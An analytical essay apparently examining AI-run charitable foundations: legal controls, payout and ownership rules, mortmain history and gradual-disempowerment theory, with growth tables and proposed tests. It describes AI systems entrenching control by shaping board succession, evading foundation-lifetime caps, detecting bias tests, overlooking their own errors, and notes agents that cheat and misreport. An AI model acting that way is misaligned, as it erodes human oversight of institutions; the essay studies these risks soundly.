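In England and Wales, a public body called the Charity Commission has a similar suspension power. Once it has opened a formal inquiry and found misconduct, mismanagement or a need to protect a charity's property, it can act without first going to court. It can suspend trustees, order a bank not to release money, restrict the charity's transactions and appoint an interim manager. The charity can challenge most of these orders before a tribunal. The Commission has about 500 staff for about 170,000 registered charities.

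The Commission can suspend trustees, officers, agents and employees, but software is none of these in law. It can still order a bank to stop a payment, whether a person or a program approved it. The rules on standing are also more generous, because any person "interested" in a charity can ask the Commission for permission to sue, though that term does not include everyone who cares about the charity's work.

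The Commission can still be slow. In 2009 it registered the Cup Trust, whose only trustee was a company in the British Virgin Islands. The trust took in more than £170 million through a tax-avoidance scheme and gave a tiny fraction of it to good causes. The Commission did not open a formal inquiry until 2013, after the press had exposed the scheme.

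## What would AI-run foundations do to control of institutions?

AI-run foundations could shift control over charitable money from people to software, along with some influence over the universities, newspapers and charities that depend on it. One foundation with $50 million would make little difference, but thousands of them over several decades might, because people have few ways to regain control of a foundation once they stop exercising it. American law limits how much foundations can save and which companies they can own, but Congress wrote those limits to restrain human donors.

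### Why control might last in a foundation

An AI system's influence could last much longer in the example foundation than in an ordinary company, where new owners or a new board could replace the system. The foundation has no owners, its directors choose their successors, and the purpose its founder set has no end date.

If the directors ask the AI system for a shortlist whenever a board seat opens, then within perhaps fifteen years every director will have come from one of its lists. If the system slightly favors candidates who are comfortable with AI, the board will fill with people inclined to trust the system, even though nobody planned this.

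The legal structure that has kept Denmark's foundation-owned companies under self-electing boards for generations would protect an AI system's influence just as well.

### From advice to dependence

The example foundation's directors could lose practical control through a series of sensible decisions. In the first year, the system ranks applications and a programme officer reads them all. By the third year, its rankings usually match hers, so the board lets it award the small grants. She leaves in the fifth year, and the directors don't replace her, which saves her salary. By the twelfth year, the application form has grown longer to suit the software, and nobody at the foundation has ever assessed an application by hand. The directors can still switch the system off, but they would then have 2,000 applications and not know how to choose among them.

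Unlike a board that merely rubber-stamps decisions, a dependent board no longer knows how to review them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same process in government. Officials treat human judgement as a bottleneck and bypass it, so people get less practice and become worse at challenging the system, which makes bypassing them again seem reasonable. These people keep their votes and formal authority throughout. This is a theory about future institutions, and the paper does not measure how quickly the process happens.

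Values may also shift while people still do much of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. A programme officer who lets an assistant draft her assessments might handle three times as many applications and gradually adopt the assistant's standards for a good project.

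*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost the practical ability to shape objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements, and have no realistic way to regain it. The example foundation would not meet that test in its twelfth year, because it could hire an experienced grant-maker and recover after a difficult few months. If most foundations had dismissed their programme officers at about the same time, there might be few experienced grant-makers left to hire.

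### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that such changes could add up to a catastrophe. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and co-operation, so they cannot neglect people too badly. If AI replaces the labour, that need disappears and people's deliberate control gets weaker.

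Kulveit and colleagues' clearest evidence is the "rentier state", a government funded by income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes. Such governments tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by taxes from AI companies to behave similarly, since it would lose little by ignoring its citizens even if they still voted.

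An endowed foundation already resembles a rentier state because it lives on investment income and needs nothing from its applicants, but it does need its staff. A programme officer who thinks a grant is corrupt can refuse to process it, resign or call a journalist. When software replaces her, the foundation no longer needs the co-operation of one of the few people it depended on.

Institutions as a whole could drift away from what people want even if no AI system were hostile and each one followed its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues expect influence in one area to be used to gain influence in another, so the drift could also spread. For instance, AI-run foundations might fund research institutes that argue for looser rules on such foundations.

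Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force companies and states to hand decisions to AI, because those that refuse will fall behind. This part of the theory fits foundations poorly, since a foundation with an endowment can keep its human staff indefinitely without going bankrupt. Its directors are therefore freer than most managers to refuse automation, but they also won't lose ground to competitors if they automate badly.

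### Who would own the money?

Tom Davidson makes the main case against the theory in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025. Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the theory either depend on misaligned AI, meaning systems that don't pursue what people intend, or end with a few humans holding most of the power. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them, and governments could tax what the systems earned. Political leaders and company bosses would also have good reason to ask a truthful AI adviser whether they were about to lose control.

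The critics' best argument is that shareholders want to keep their wealth and can vote to protect it. This is a strong reply for companies, but it doesn't work for a foundation, because no human owns its capital. If the example foundation's AI system gradually took control, nobody would lose personal wealth, and the directors might welcome having less work.

Foundations are a small part of the American economy so far. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule* counts about 125,000 American grant-making foundations and puts private foundations' giving in 2022 at more than $105 billion, about 0.4 per cent of the country's economic output. Even if software ran every one of them, people would still control most of the economy unless the foundations' share grew a great deal.

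Matthew Barnett raises a different objection in a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper. He argues that a peaceful loss of relative power need not be bad, since the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and few people now regret it. But the aristocrats' power passed to other humans, who could use it for their own benefit. Whether the comparison holds for AI depends on what the systems would do with the power and whether their interests count morally.

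### How fast could the money grow?

The calculations below assume that the example foundation starts with $50 million and receives no further gifts. Each year it earns the same return after inflation and pays out 5 per cent of the assets it held at the start of the year, so its assets grow by the return minus 5 per cent. The last column also assumes that the economy grows by 2 per cent a year.

| Yearly return after inflation | Assets after 50 years | Payout in the following year | Share of the economy compared with today |
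|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $30 million | $1.5 million | About a fifth |
| 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | About a third |
| 7% | $135 million | $6.7 million | The same |
| 12% | $1.5 billion | $74 million | Eleven times as large |

At a 7 per cent return, the foundation nearly triples in size but only keeps pace with the economy. The worry about accumulation therefore depends on returns of around 12 per cent. Few investors have earned that much above inflation for 50 years. An AI system might manage it for a while by investing better than everyone else, but rival investors would soon use similar systems. If AI raised returns for everybody, the economy would probably grow faster too, and the foundation's share would rise more slowly than in the table.

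The results depend on when in the year the foundation pays out its 5 per cent. If it paid at the start of each year, before earning that year's return, it would have $113 million after 50 years at a 7 per cent return and $1.1 billion at 12 per cent.

The 1.39 per cent federal tax on foundations' investment income (IRS, *Tax on net investment income*) does not change these totals. The IRS subtracts the tax from the amount a foundation must distribute, so a foundation that distributes only the minimum loses 5 per cent of its assets with or without the tax.

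Even in the 12 per cent case, where the foundation grows fast, it would give away about $1 billion over the 50 years. A critic of AI control may find the grants more troubling than the savings, because whoever chooses them influences the institutions that receive them.

### The payout rule

Americans have worried about the power of foundations for more than a century. *Private Foundation's Topsy Turvy Road* (Byrnes, 2004) describes official reports from 1916 onwards that accused foundations of avoiding tax and controlling the nation's economy and public policy. Other inquiries, including one by the Treasury in 1965, found little abuse and recommended modest changes. Wright Patman, a congressman from Texas, campaigned against foundations in the 1960s. HistPhil (2020) traces how his allegations and the Treasury's proposals led to the Tax Reform Act of 1969.

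This history supports Jedlička's criticism, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), that theories of gradual disempowerment describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out resistance from people who notice, object and organise. Davidson similarly expects societies to deal with gradual problems as they appear. They did so with foundations, but the act came 53 years after the first report.

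The act made private foundations distribute money every year. Some had built up large assets without making grants to match, according to Philanthropy Roundtable, a group that represents donors. Congress discussed a rate of 3 or 3.5 per cent, and the rate is now 5 per cent of the assets that a foundation does not use directly for charity. At a 7 per cent return, the example foundation would grow to $355 million in 50 years under a 3 per cent rule, compared with $135 million under the 5 per cent rule.

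Reasonable running costs count towards the 5 per cent, so the example foundation can meet the rule with its $2.2 million of grants and $300,000 of expenses. If its AI system kept the $2.5 million instead, the foundation would owe a 30 per cent tax, or $750,000, for each year of delay. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a further 100 per cent tax applies if the foundation does not make up the shortfall within 90 days of being notified. The foundation may set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects.

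Public charities have no such rule. Operating foundations, which run their own programmes, are also exempt from this tax, according to an IRS guide, but they must meet separate spending tests to qualify.

The payout rule slows the accumulation of assets, but it doesn't restrict who chooses the grants, so an AI system could comply with it and still choose every grant.

Another rule discourages the risky investing that a 12 per cent return might require. Under section 4944 of the *Internal Revenue Code* (GovInfo), a foundation that makes an investment that jeopardises its purpose owes 10 per cent of the amount invested for each year. A manager who knowingly took part owes the same percentage, up to $10,000 per investment. As with self-dealing, a director who never reviewed the investment owes nothing.

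### The limit on owning companies

The 1969 act also stopped most American foundations from controlling companies as Danish ones do. According to the IRS, Congress wanted to prevent people from keeping control of a business by giving it to their own foundation. A private foundation and its insiders may together hold no more than 20 per cent of a company's voting stock, or 35 per cent if unrelated people have effective control. A foundation that receives more as a gift normally has five years to sell the excess. After that it owes a tax of 10 per cent of the excess holding's value each year, and eventually 200 per cent if it still does not sell.

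In 2018, Congress added an exception that lets a foundation own all the voting stock of a company if the foundation did not buy any of its stake and the company pays over its net operating income, less a reasonable reserve, within 120 days of each year's end. The company must also operate independently of the foundation's major donors. No major donor or relative of such a donor may be a director, officer, manager, employee or contractor of the company. Most of the foundation's directors must be neither directors or officers of the company nor relatives of a major donor.

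These tests would not catch a donor who left her instructions in software. Suppose the example foundation's founder gives it a publishing company, writes the goals for the AI system that manages the company, and then retires. The foundation adopts the same system to make its grants. The two boards have no members in common, so the company and the foundation appear independent, but the same instructions govern both. If the company later paid her to adjust the software, she would become a contractor and the exception would no longer apply.

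The requirement that the foundation must not have bought its stake is more useful, because it prevents an AI-run foundation from using its endowment to buy one company after another. The foundation could still buy up to 20 per cent of each.

### Mortmain

English kings faced an older version of the problem. When a medieval landholder died, the heir owed a payment to the Crown or another lord. The land could return to the lord if the holder died without heirs or committed a serious crime. A monastery did not die or commit such crimes, so land that passed to it stopped producing this income. Lawyers called such ownership *mortmain*, or "dead hand". Statutes of 1279 and 1290 restricted transfers of land to the Church, though the Crown could license exceptions.

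Church bodies found ways around the law. For example, they had other people hold land for their benefit, until Parliament banned this in 1391. England kept some form of mortmain law until 1960.

In 1969, the American Congress considered a more direct limit, Senator Albert Gore Sr.'s proposal to cap how long foundations could exist. According to Capital Research Center, a conservative group, an early version of the Senate's bill included the cap, but opponents defeated it. A similar cap on AI-run foundations would end the 12 per cent scenario early. It would also close foundations that were doing well, and an AI system might move the money to a new foundation just before the deadline, much as the monasteries used other people's names.

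Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI-generated revenue more heavily. They expect these measures to work only temporarily, because people will have a growing incentive to evade them. Restricting ownership would barely affect an AI-run foundation, since the foundation owns the money and the AI system only decides how to spend it.

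All of these rules depend on someone enforcing them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that law can protect people from much more capable AI systems only while those systems would lose too much by breaking it. If the law still binds after people have lost their own leverage, their protection depends on whether the enforcer serves human interests. Federal penalties on foundations are heavy, but the IRS examines few returns. If the IRS used the same AI model that ran the foundations to choose which returns to examine, the model might overlook its own mistakes.

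### One model, many foundations

A charity that one foundation refuses can apply to another. This protection matters because grant-makers often misjudge applicants. Suppose a good charity applies to five foundations, each of which has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly refusing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same AI model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 1 in 5.

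The real figure would fall somewhere between these, because the foundations would have different purposes and give the model different instructions. But an update to the model could change decisions at hundreds of foundations at once. If it made the model slightly more likely to reject applications in Spanish, Spanish-speaking charities across the country might lose funding, while each foundation would see only a few unusual refusals.

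Shared models could also weaken the limit on how much of a company a foundation can own. Five foundations with unrelated founders could each hold 20 per cent of a company's voting stock. If all five let the same model decide how to vote, that model would in effect control the company. The tax code can count foundations together when the same people control them, but a model is not a person. The IRS could argue that the model's supplier controlled all five, though it would probably need evidence that the supplier had influenced the votes.

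### Control by a founder or developer

Software can look impartial while carrying out someone's wishes. A founder who dislikes trade unions could tell the software to favour projects with "flexible staffing" and then leave the board. Twenty years later, the directors may see this criterion as a neutral measure of efficiency. The Treasury's 1965 report recommended that after 25 years a donor and related people should hold no more than a quarter of a foundation's board seats, according to Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation*. Congress did not adopt this limit, which would not apply to a founder's instructions to the software anyway.

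The developer of the underlying model has more influence than any one founder, because it can affect every foundation that uses the model. A small bias would be hard to detect. Suppose 40 of the example foundation's 2,000 applicants are groups that criticise AI companies. The foundation funds 76 applicants a year, or 3.8 per cent, so about 1.5 of the critics should receive grants. If the model halved their chances, none would receive a grant in 46 per cent of years. But the same would happen in 21 per cent of years with an unbiased model, so a single year without grants to critics would be weak evidence of bias.

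The foundation could test for bias by taking 200 old applications, adding a sentence criticising the model's developer to a copy of each, and comparing the scores. This would reveal even a modest bias, unless the model detected the test.

In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) proposes that governments require developers to give outside companies deep access to their models, so that those companies can adjust the models' behaviour for different customers. A foundation could then choose a company to fit the model to its purpose. This would reduce the developer's control and make foundations' systems less alike. Some biases from the original training would remain, and the foundation would have to trust the company it chose.

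### The case for AI stewards

Davidson questions the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might do better in all three respects. In that case, keeping people in charge could be "a grave mistake".

This argument may be strongest for foundations. A founder cannot supervise her directors after her death, and they may slowly redirect her money to their own causes. A director might do this to favour an old college or advance a career, but an AI system has neither.

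An AI executive also has less reason to break the federal rules against self-enrichment, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026), because it draws no salary and has no relatives to hire. Kulveit and colleagues concede that AI officials would not take bribes or build independent power bases, as long as people succeeded in controlling them. The foundation would still have to watch its supplier and its applicants.

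If software cut the example foundation's running costs from $300,000 to $100,000 a year, the foundation could make 20 more grants of $10,000 each year. If it was spending only the minimum required by the payout rule, it would have to use the savings for its purpose.

Better records may be the most practical advantage. A foundation that has kept the same version of its software can assess last year's 2,000 applications again in an afternoon, with the applicants' names removed, and compare the results, which nobody can ask a programme officer to do. If somebody runs this test, it could reveal unfair treatment that would stay hidden in a human-run office.

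### Evidence that would help to decide

Most of the case for AI stewardship depends on the systems being well aligned, but current AI agents still cheat and sometimes misreport what they have done. Long-term trials would be more informative than arguments about future systems. Researchers could recruit 40 similar foundations, randomly assign 20 to use AI for most decisions, and have independent reviewers judge after ten years how closely each had followed its purpose. If the AI-run group did as well as the others or better, the case for stewardship would be much stronger.

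That result would not address the worry about dependence, since a foundation can make excellent grants while its directors forget how to run it. A foundation could test whether its directors still can by switching its AI system off for a month every two years. If they could do the work each time, even slowly, they would still have real control. If they postponed the shutdown because the foundation could no longer function without the system, Kulveit and colleagues' account would look more accurate.

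Regulators could look for wider effects by comparing refusals across foundations. If AI-run foundations using the same model turned down the same charities much more often than human-run foundations did, charities refused by one would be losing the chance of funding from another. Regulators could also check whether AI-run foundations paid out only the legal minimum of 5 per cent. The median foundation pays out more than that, according to The Washington Times (2025). If a group of AI-run foundations stayed at the minimum while their assets grew faster than the economy, that would be a reason to raise it.
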